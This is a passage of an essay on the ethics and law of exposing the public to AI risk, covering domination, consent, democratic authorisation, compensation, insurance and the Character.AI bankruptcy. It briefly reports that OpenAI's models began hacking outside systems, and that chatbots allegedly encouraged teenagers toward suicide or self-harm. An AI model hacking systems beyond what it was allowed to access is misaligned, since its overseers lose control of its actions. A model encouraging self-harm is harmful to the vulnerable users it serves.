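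John Oberdiek argues that putting people at risk takes away some of their options. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Even if nobody steps on it, people can no longer safely walk there, so they have fewer acceptable paths and less control over their own lives. Bowen replies that the sleeping housemate was not choosing anything, and that it is hard to name an option the shooter took from her. He adds that a baby has no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby would clearly be wrong.

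Oberdiek's account fits a local danger better than a global one. A dangerous driverless car removes the option of crossing a particular street safely. A model that slightly raises the chance of a pandemic makes every option a little more dangerous, but it may leave people with the same options as before. Oberdiek could say that a developer has narrowed everyone's options even if no catastrophe happens, but this is hard to believe for a risk of 1 in 20 million a year, the bottom of the range for the biological weapon discussed earlier.

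### Power over other people's safety

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) looks instead at the relationship between the people who control a risk and the people who bear it. It begins with Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving test cars and threw rocks at them. One resident, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, said he didn't want to be "their real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test.

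Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the companies dominated these residents. They draw on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one person dominates another if the first can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still not free, because the master could change his mind. Similarly, people whose safety depends on a company's goodwill have a complaint even if the company is careful and nobody gets hurt.

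Some companies had moved their tests to Arizona to avoid stricter rules in other states, and the residents had no formal say in the decision. *Imposing Risks: A Morally Risky Affair* also includes domination among the ways imposing risk can be wrong, and adds exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability. A company that seeks out the people with the least legal protection might be guilty of both.

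On this account, an AI developer with a clean record resembles the kind master. It may have excellent safeguards and good intentions, but it still decides how much danger everyone else faces. At Anthropic, for example, the company's own staff make the final decision. The European Commission's power to fine developers and restrict their models does limit this control, however, and Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination comes in degrees. Their remedies include giving the people at risk a say in decisions, ways to contest them, and institutions that can hold those who impose the risk to account. Making a model safer would reduce the danger to people without giving them any of these powers.

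A version of the paralysis objection also applies to the domination account, since someone who throws a frisbee in a park exposes strangers to risk at her own discretion. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that this may be a reason not to throw it, but that the benefits outweigh that reason. Yet they also write that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. To rely on both claims, they need to explain why benefits count in the park but not in Chandler. Otherwise, a developer could argue that future cures outweigh its domination of the public, which would reopen the dispute about how to weigh benefits.

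People in a park, like drivers on a road, can usually impose similar risks on each other, whereas the public cannot put an AI company at comparable risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm think equals can dominate each other too, as two drunk drivers do, but unequal power still gives the residents of Chandler a further complaint. The account is also hard to apply to babies and animals, whose interests matter even though Pettit's idea of freedom concerns adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that imposing a risk on them may be wrong for other reasons.

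A limit on probability does not address domination, but it is still needed, because an elected parliament with full control over the five developers could approve a 10.1% chance of killing everyone. Giving each exposed person a veto cannot be the remedy, because one refusal among eight billion people would stop any release, however small the risk.

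## Consent by individuals and authorisation by the public

A surgeon who cuts a patient open does not violate the patient's rights if the patient has consented. If everyone whom AI puts at risk had consented to that risk, developers would have a simple answer to the charge that they violate people's rights.

Agreement counts as consent only under certain conditions, which *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces to medicine. The Hippocratic tradition encouraged doctors to hide most things from their patients. Medical ethics came to require informed consent only in the twentieth century, partly in response to wartime atrocities. The patient must have the relevant information, be competent to decide and be free to refuse. Consent also normally covers a particular purpose, and the person who gave it can withdraw it.

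Pistilli and Trevelin argue that AI undermines the limits on purpose and time in people's consent to the use of their personal data. A voice actor may let a company use her recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could imitate her endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. If she later changes her mind, the company can hardly remove her recordings' influence without retraining the model. Consent to a risk from AI has similar weaknesses. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, however many people withdraw their consent.

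### Who has agreed to what

Paying users have the best claim to have consented, because they clicked a button to accept the terms. But few people read the terms they accept. In an experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for an invented social network, and almost all missed a clause that promised their first-born child as payment. Even a careful reader learns little from a general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes, because it doesn't include how often the chatbot gets a drug dose wrong.

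A company could get a user's informed consent to the risk of a wrong answer about a drug dose by telling her the model's error rate when she asks. If she read it and carried on, she would have consented only to the risk to herself. She cannot consent on behalf of the people who would be killed by a biological weapon that another user made with the model's help.

An employee whose employer brings in an AI system to control dangerous machinery may be free to refuse the risk only by resigning. A hospital could give a patient more choice by telling her that a model will read her scan, explaining how its error rate compares with a radiologist's, and offering her the radiologist instead. Her agreement would then meet all the conditions for medical consent, as long as the hospital still employed enough radiologists to make the offer genuine.

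Bystanders have not expressly agreed to the risk. A developer might reply that they accept it tacitly, by enjoying the benefits of AI and not objecting. John Locke argued similarly in 1689 that even travelling on a country's highways counts as tacit consent to its government. David Hume objected in 1748 that this is like saying a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

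Silence sometimes counts as consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes a new date and asks for objections, those who stay silent have agreed to it. The philosopher A. John Simmons set out the conditions for this in 1979: people must know that they are being asked to agree, have an easy way to object before a clear deadline, and not suffer too much for objecting. Nobody asked the residents of Chandler for their agreement in this way before testing driverless cars there, and the world's population has not been asked about engineered pandemics either.

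Leaving an AI company doesn't free a person from the risk either. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026) quotes his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Resigning ended his part in the work, but he still faces the same risk as everyone else.

Citizens of other countries are in a weaker position than local bystanders because they cannot complain to a politician who needs their vote. People not yet born cannot consent, so someone would have to do it for them. In medicine, such consent has limits. Under US research rules, parents can enrol a child in a study that offers the child no direct benefit, but normally only if the risk is minimal or slightly higher. By the same reasoning, people alive today could not give up the existence of later generations in return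 for cures for themselves.

### Whether it is enough that people would agree

Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that she would agree if she could. A developer could similarly argue that anyone who understood the benefits of AI would accept its risks.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. The same objection applies to cost-benefit analysis, because people who would have accepted a risk in return for payment have not agreed to bear it if nobody has paid them.

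In an emergency, a doctor can treat an unconscious patient without her consent because the doctor cannot wait for her to wake up and the treatment is for her own good. An AI developer, by contrast, could ask the public for consent, and many of the benefits of AI may go to people other than those who bear the risk. People's answers would also differ, since in Jones's model the poor have more reason than the rich to gamble on a dangerous AI.

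Dworkin thought that hypothetical agreement could still be used to argue that something is fair. If poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, one may say that they would all have agreed beforehand to abandon the hand. She means that abandoning it is obviously fair, which she could have said without mentioning an agreement. A developer that appeals to what people would accept therefore needs to explain why accepting it would be reasonable for them. Contractualism makes those reasons central through its test of reasonable rejection.

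### Giving everyone a veto

If only actual consent counts, each person exposed to a shared risk can stop it. Suppose one person in a thousand would refuse a particular risk, and each decides independently. The chance that everyone in a group of N people agrees is then 0.999^N, which is about 90% for 100 people, 37% for 1,000, and less than 1 in 20,000 for 10,000. Among eight billion people, about eight million would refuse, and the chance that everyone agrees is effectively zero.

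Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent cannot simply be carried over from medicine to public decisions about risk. If a volunteer refuses to join an ordinary clinical trial, the trial continues without her. But nobody can opt out of the risk from a dangerous model, so requiring everyone's consent would let one person's refusal decide the matter for everyone.

Giving everyone a veto would favour caution over progress. Any one person could impose a delay on someone dying of a disease that AI might soon cure, even though the dying person has not consented to the delay. People could also refuse in the hope of being paid to change their minds.

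Medical research has its own exceptions for when researchers cannot ask for consent. American rules allow them to test emergency treatments on unconscious patients whose lives are in danger, if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the patients themselves may benefit. An ethics board must approve the study, and the researchers must first consult the community and publicise their plans. In a trial of a blood substitute called PolyHeme that began in 2003, local residents could refuse in advance by wearing a bracelet.

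These rules are a better precedent for AI than the consent form because they allow some people to be exposed to a risk they never agreed to, but require other protections in return. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which is similar to what the duty to publicise requires, but the company has no matching duty to consult the people exposed.

It is reasonable to demand individual consent when an organisation can limit a risk to the people who accept it, as a chatbot's operator or a hospital often can. Someone has to make a single decision for everyone when nobody can limit the risk in this way.

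### From a public decision to a permissible risk

A democratic public seems the natural candidate to make that decision. The argument that its approval makes a risk permissible has four steps:

1. Nobody can limit certain risks to the people who agree to them, so someone must decide for everyone.
2. When people disagree about such a decision, a fair democratic procedure treats them as equals by giving each an equal say.
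3. Those who lose have reason to accept the result, provided that it respects their basic rights.
4. Therefore, a developer that stays within a level of risk approved in this way does not wrong the people it exposes.

Austria came close to this ideal in 1978, when it held a referendum on whether to start up Zwentendorf, a nuclear power station it had already built. About 50.5% of voters said no, and the station never opened. If about 15,000 of them had voted yes instead, the remaining opponents would have had to live with a danger they had rejected. But they could not have complained that nobody had asked them, or that their votes counted for less than anyone else's.

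The restriction in the third step matters because a majority could vote to put a dangerous plant in a town where everyone opposed it, and the vote would not answer the town's complaint. The harm can also fall on a minority without anyone intending it. AI models can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). An English-speaking majority could approve a model because it passed safety tests in English, and leave speakers of other languages with a risk the tests did not measure. Public approval therefore needs something like HSE's ceilings on individual risk to protect people who are outvoted.

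The fourth step applies only to risks that the public has considered. The ministers who accepted the danger at Canvey Island had considered a specific level of risk. When European legislators passed the AI Act, however, they authorised only a procedure and left companies to set the level of systemic risk.

Voters also need good information, which they would often have lacked in 2026. For example, readers could not have learned about the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters from the company's February Risk Report. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the public doesn't know about such warnings, it cannot be said to accept the risk they describe.

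Future people cannot vote, though voters may care about their own descendants. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner to advocate for future generations. The commissioner can advise public bodies and require them to respond, but cannot overrule their decisions.

### People outside the country that decides

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would leave out about 96% of the people a global catastrophe could kill. Austria has a smaller version of this problem. It rejected nuclear power, but Austrians have no vote on whether the Czech nuclear station at Temelín, not far from the border, stays open.

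At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July had never before taken part in any discussion of AI.

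Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed at the summit that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted this to be a condition of sale. The switch would give a small country something like a patient's right to withdraw consent. It would protect Barbadians from a faulty model in their own banks or hospitals, but not from a pandemic or cyberattack that someone used the same model to start elsewhere.

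A UN agreement would cover more of the people at risk than any national law could. But governments would negotiate it, and some of them aren't accountable to voters. If each country had one vote, Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would count as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Such an agreement could claim the consent of states, which is valuable but falls short of the consent of their people.

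### Decisions made inside companies

For now, companies usually decide for themselves whether to release a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the power to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time, with consequences for those who fail to act. They conclude that, at most AI laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The European Commission is now a partial exception because it can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but this would not prevent a company from using the model internally in California.

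Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before a rocket launch, the team asks each station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. A veto works well in a launch because only a few people have one, and each has a defined job. They propose a supervisor with similar authority to stop an AI system. The public could authorise the supervisor to act on its behalf, which would keep much of a veto's appeal without giving one to each of eight billion people.

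In his September essay on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and argues that slower progress would give society more time to deliberate. In the first step of his plan, every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In the second, which he calls "democratic coordination", companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

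"Democratic" here describes the countries where the companies operate, not how the decision is made. Agreement between companies could make everyone safer, since no company would fear falling behind its competitors by slowing down. But it would be public authorisation only if a legislature had approved the limits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei is asking people to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf also expects evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they watch.

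Karpf's objection is strong against a voluntary scheme but weaker against a law. Amodei had already asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and his November essay includes evaluators among five proposed principles for legislation. If Congress adopted those principles after open debate, it would matter less that a chief executive had suggested them. Karpf's concern would remain that a company with a large lead and a lot of money will shape the rules to suit itself.

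The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced with six companies on 29 September 2026, is closer to a company promise than to a law. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports Mark Zuckerberg as saying that companies will carry out internal risk reviews, outside auditors will check them, and boards of directors will independently review the auditors' reports. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", and Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation.

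An elected president backed the accord, so it has more public standing than a policy that a company writes alone. But Congress did not vote on it, and the companies joined voluntarily. Audits do not authorise a risk by themselves either, because the public may still think the danger too high after an auditor confirms that a company followed its procedure and estimated the danger honestly.

### What polls and citizens' assemblies can authorise

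In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, began a campaign called the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticises companies for proceeding without "broad public consent".

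More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call for a superintelligence ban by the time of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Their political range is clear from the title of Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. One signatory writes in *The perpetual technological cage* that without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks but not the gains.

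Requiring both conditions is sensible because public support cannot make an unsafe system safe, and experts who agree that a system is safe enough have no authority to accept the remaining risk for everyone else. But the Statement does not specify how much support counts as strong, or whether the public is American or global.

The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that about 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The margin of sampling error for a sample of this size is about two percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap.

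The wording matters more, because the 64% combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never agree. Transformer puts the share of Americans who would never agree at 30%, so almost a third of the public might remain opposed even with proof of safety. The word "proven" also sets a standard that no technology meets. None of the survey's answers includes a probability, so we cannot tell whether people who want proof before development would accept a 1 in 20 million yearly risk of death if someone explained how it compared with lightning.

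In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 55% said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Many of them presumably already used AI products, which is another reason not to treat use as tacit consent.

Poll results can therefore refute a claim that the public has accepted a risk, but they cannot count as public authorisation. This would be true even if 64% had favoured rapid development. Respondents answer in a few seconds, often without hearing the arguments, and know that their answers bind nobody. Both surveys also covered only Americans and predate the incidents of 2026.

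Citizens' assemblies try to remedy the lack of information by selecting people at random and giving them time to question experts. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a global assembly independent of both AI companies and governments. They argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure rival companies or countries that everyone is slowing down, and they hope that a more independent witness could.

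Random selection would also include foreigners, whom national votes exclude. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population would include about 40 Americans and more than 170 Indians. It would have about a 3% chance of including anyone from Barbados, so it would need reserved seats or several rounds of selection to represent small countries.

An assembly's members would be well informed, but the public could neither choose nor remove them. This is a reason to let an assembly advise on a limit and leave the binding decision to others. In 2017, for example, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, but the law changed only after a referendum and an act of parliament in 2018. No institution can yet hold a worldwide referendum.

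## Compensation for those who bear the risk

A developer that cannot ask eight billion people for permission could pay them instead. On this view, a company may impose a risk on people without their consent if its payment leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. This standard is stricter than the Kaldor–Hicks test, which doesn't require anyone to pay, but it doesn't give each person a veto.

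In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and A. Douglas Melamed distinguished legal rules that require permission ("property rules") from those that require only payment ("liability rules"). Under a property rule, a homeowner can refuse any buyer, however high the offer. A careless driver who crashes into the house is subject to a liability rule and owes whatever a court decides the damage is worth, even if the owner would never have agreed to that price. Calabresi and Melamed added that the law forbids some transfers even between willing parties, such as selling oneself into slavery.

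Calabresi and Melamed defend payment rules mainly because bargaining can be too expensive or can fail. If a town wants to turn land with a thousand owners into a park, each owner can hold out for most of the gain, and the sale may collapse even though everyone could have profited. Drivers cannot negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit. But Calabresi and Melamed also explain that the law punishes a thief, as well as making him pay for what he took, because otherwise anyone could turn a permission rule into a payment rule by taking first and paying later. A developer that offers to pay for the risks it imposes assumes that a payment rule, rather than a permission rule, protects people's lives, and it still has to argue for that.

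### Nozick's objections to paying afterwards

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asked why a society should forbid any violation of rights if the violator fully compensates the victim. One of his answers was that people would fear being assaulted even if they knew they would be fully compensated. If the law allowed assault as long as attackers paid compensation, people who were never attacked would also live in fear, and no attacker would owe them anything. No single attacker would have caused their fear, since it would come from the general permission.

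This seems right about assault but less clear for AI. People fear only the risks they know about, so a developer that kept a danger secret would cause less fear than one that published it. If fear were the whole objection, secrecy would make imposing a risk easier to justify, which is absurd.

Nozick's other main objection is that compensating people without first getting their permission unfairly gives all the gains to whoever imposes the risk. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $1 billion to its developer, and that $100 million would fully compensate the people exposed. If the developer needed their permission, they might hold out for $500 million. If it only has to compensate them, they get $100 million and the developer keeps $900 million. But Nozick accepted that negotiating beforehand is sometimes impossible or very expensive, and he was more willing to allow an action with compensation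 in those cases.

Nozick also thought that people who forbid a risky activity can owe compensation. If the public bars a man with epilepsy from driving because he might have a seizure, it should compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by helping with his taxi fares. Nozick limited this principle to ordinary activities that are important in people's lives, and he denied that anyone must pay a person to give up Russian roulette. An AI company would find it hard to argue that training an exceptionally dangerous model is more like driving than Russian roulette, so it would have a weak claim to compensation if the public forbade the training.

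### Payment for exposure and payment for harm

A company could pay everyone it puts at risk, or only those it harms. Suppose it tests delivery robots in a town of 10,000 people, each of whom has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that would cost $50,000 to put right.

If the company pays for exposure, it gives every resident $50, their expected loss, at a total cost of $500,000. About ten people are then injured, and each has $50 towards a loss of $50,000. If the company pays for harm, it gives those ten people $50,000 each and everyone else nothing, which costs it the same on average. Before anyone is injured, each resident has the same expected payment under both schemes, but only payment for harm fully compensates the people who are injured.

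Payment for exposure would work better if residents could spend the $50 on insurance, since that would be a fair premium for full cover. A major advantage of such payments is that people receive the money before they are hurt, so getting it doesn't depend on surviving, proving anything or finding a company that can still pay. The weakness is that setting the right amount requires knowing the risk. In the earlier example, the yearly risk of death from a new biological weapon was between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 50,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the correct payment would be between 50 cents and $200 per person per year. Worldwide, that is between $4 billion and $1.6 trillion a year, to be divided among everyone responsible.

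Courts rarely order payment for exposure alone. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter at Grand Central Terminal in New York, was covered in asbestos dust for about an hour each working day for three years. His expert witnesses put his extra risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5%. At $10 million per expected death, that risk would be valued at $100,000 to $500,000. In 1997 the US Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for emotional distress under the federal law on railway workers, because he had no symptoms of disease. The Court worried about a flood of trivial claims, which would be a much larger problem for a technology that exposes everyone.

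### What payment for harm needs

The guarantee of payment that McCarthy relied on compensates people for bearing a risk only if they can count on being paid.

Compensation can only reach victims who survive. Until Parliament intervened in 1846, English common law gave a dead person's family nothing for the death. Today, the parents of a child killed in England usually receive little beyond funeral costs and a fixed bereavement award, which the government set at £15,120 in 2020. That is a small fraction of the £1 million value HSE places on preventing a death. A larger award would help the parents and make companies more careful, but it would still not compensate the child, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

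Money must also be able to replace what the victim lost. The political theorist Robert Goodin distinguished in 1989 between compensation that gives people the means to pursue the same ends as before and compensation that helps them pursue different ones. A wheelchair ramp may let an injured woman keep her job. A holiday might, in principle, make a bereaved father as happy as he was before his son died, but he could reasonably say that it did not replace what he had lost. Economists treat the two kinds of compensation as equivalent when they measure welfare, so compensation looks more effective in their models than it does to victims.

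To win compensation in court, a claimant must usually prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that ten people in a million die of some illness each year, and that an AI system raises the number to fourteen. The system causes four of the deaths, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only 29%, so all fourteen families would lose. If the number rose to twenty-one instead, the chance would be 52%, and all twenty-one families could win, including ten whose relatives would have died anyway.

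Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court considered claims by women who had developed cancer after their mothers took a drug called DES during pregnancy, but who could not show which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. A similar rule might help if an attacker had used several companies' AI models. However, DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, while AI models may differ in which requests they refuse.

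A no-fault fund can avoid much of the difficulty. In 1986 the US Congress created a programme to compensate people injured by vaccines, which is funded by a vaccine tax of 75 cents for each disease prevented. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and if a listed injury appears within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. This comes close to what the compensation view requires, although Congress limited the payment for a death to $250,000. The programme works because doctors know most of the injuries to expect from vaccines, whereas nobody yet knows most of the injuries to expect from advanced AI.

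### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

A family may have a strong claim and still go unpaid if the company runs out of money. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families sued, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company agreed to settle five cases early in 2026, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

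On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. The lawsuits were only part of the cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". In August it was losing $8–9 million a month, much of it on computing.

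Bankruptcy puts people with unsettled claims in a worse position. The filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against the company. Injured people, including families whose settlements the company has not yet paid, are normally unsecured creditors. They get paid only after lenders whose loans are secured by particular assets and after the costs of the bankruptcy itself. If $30 million were left to cover $150 million in unsecured claims, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1 million.

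Buyers can also acquire the company's assets without taking on the claims against it. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as far as the law allows. The families could then seek a share of the sale price, but generally could not pursue the new owner for past harms. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy for this reason.

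On 2 December Character.ai named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A firm called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the larger bid is in cash. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

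On 3 December, The News International still listed private lawsuits over suicide and self-harm among the company's problems. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed in October contained no explanation of how the bankruptcy would treat these lawsuits. The families may have other sources of money, such as the company's insurers or Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders. Google joined the agreement to settle several of the cases, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. But a grieving family's compensation should not depend on whether the company that harmed their child had a rich partner.

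### Harms too large for anyone to pay

The largest AI companies can afford to settle many lawsuits like these, but they couldn't afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer with $100 billion that caused a similar disaster could pay less than 1% of that. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". The threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to worry about the other 99%, so liability does little to prevent the disaster or to compensate the victims.

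Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should impose very large punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the uninsurable risk that the developer took, and would be largest for the kinds of failure whose prevention would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

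Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suppose it also has a one-in-100 chance of causing a near miss that does $1 million in damage. If the developer had to pay $10 billion in punitive damages for a near miss, its expected payment would be 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million. The developer would then have the same financial reason to prevent the catastrophe as if it could pay for the damage.

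A court would need to know the chance of catastrophe to calculate these damages, and a company facing a $10 billion penalty would have a strong reason to hide its near misses. The US Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and here they would be 10,000 times as large. Weil's supporters can point to a 1993 case in which the Court considered the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused.

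Even if the proposal works, it would deter companies rather than compensate the people they put at risk. The money would go to the few victims of the near miss or to the state, and everyone else who had faced the catastrophe would get nothing. Deterrence may well make those people safer, and they would probably prefer that to compensation. But a developer that paid such damages could not claim to have fully compensated everyone it had put at risk.

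Most developers could not pay $10 billion either, so Weil would require them to carry liability insurance. In a later article, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, he prefers insurers to auditors chosen by developers, because insurers risk their own money on their assessment of the risk. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to inspect safeguards and to charge careless companies more.

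Insurers may not know what to charge. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government, which already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, make them do the same for the most severe AI risks. If insurers still refused to cover a model, compulsory insurance would in effect ban it. That could be sensible if the model were dangerous, but an insurer might also refuse because it could not estimate the risk or because one event could bankrupt it.

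The American nuclear industry had this problem in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses. In return, operators give up many of their legal defences after a serious accident, so victims can usually claim without proving fault.

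*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), by Cristian Trout, recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers of the most advanced models would face strict but limited liability for catastrophes and near misses, and would have to insure against it. A shared insurance pool would also give each company a reason to watch its rivals, since it would have to help pay for their accidents.

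One objection to a cap is that it moves the risk back to the public. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation for the Fukushima accident would cost 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion. If an American accident cost that much, the pool would cover less than a quarter, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. The cap is also a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure against losses above it. In 2008 the US Congressional Budget Office valued the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, but that figure depends on an estimate that a large accident is very unlikely.

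Unlimited liability is worth little if the company cannot pay. The owner of the Fukushima plant had unlimited liability under Japanese law and needed government money to compensate the victims. A guaranteed $16 billion may be better than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. This is a good argument for creating a pool, but not for capping liability, since a law could require the pool and leave each company liable for everything above it. An AI pool of the same size would cover only a thousandth of Cutler and Summers's estimate of the cost of COVID-19.

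### What victims can claim under current law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data.

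The directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The directive also ends EU countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defective items at €70 million or more, and allows them to set up funds for victims when the liable company is insolvent.

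The EU's Product Liability Directive leaves important gaps. People cannot claim compensation under it for discrimination or a breach of privacy alone, so an applicant whom hiring software rejected because of her race would have to rely on other laws. In most EU countries, a company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might cover unknown misalignment. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

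American victims depend mainly on state law and a few recent cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit. She let Garcia treat Character.AI's app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was protected speech, and she let the claims against Google continue. The case has since settled, so no jury will decide whether the app caused the death of Garcia's son, Sewell.

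Another Florida case did reach a jury. In August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides. The jury found Tesla one-third responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. About $200 million of the award was punitive damages.

Legislators have started to make such claims easier. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. California's SB 53, by contrast, provides no compensation to victims of the catastrophes it defines. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the damage that counts as a catastrophe, and only the state's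 attorney general can seek them.

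## Fair shares of risk and benefit

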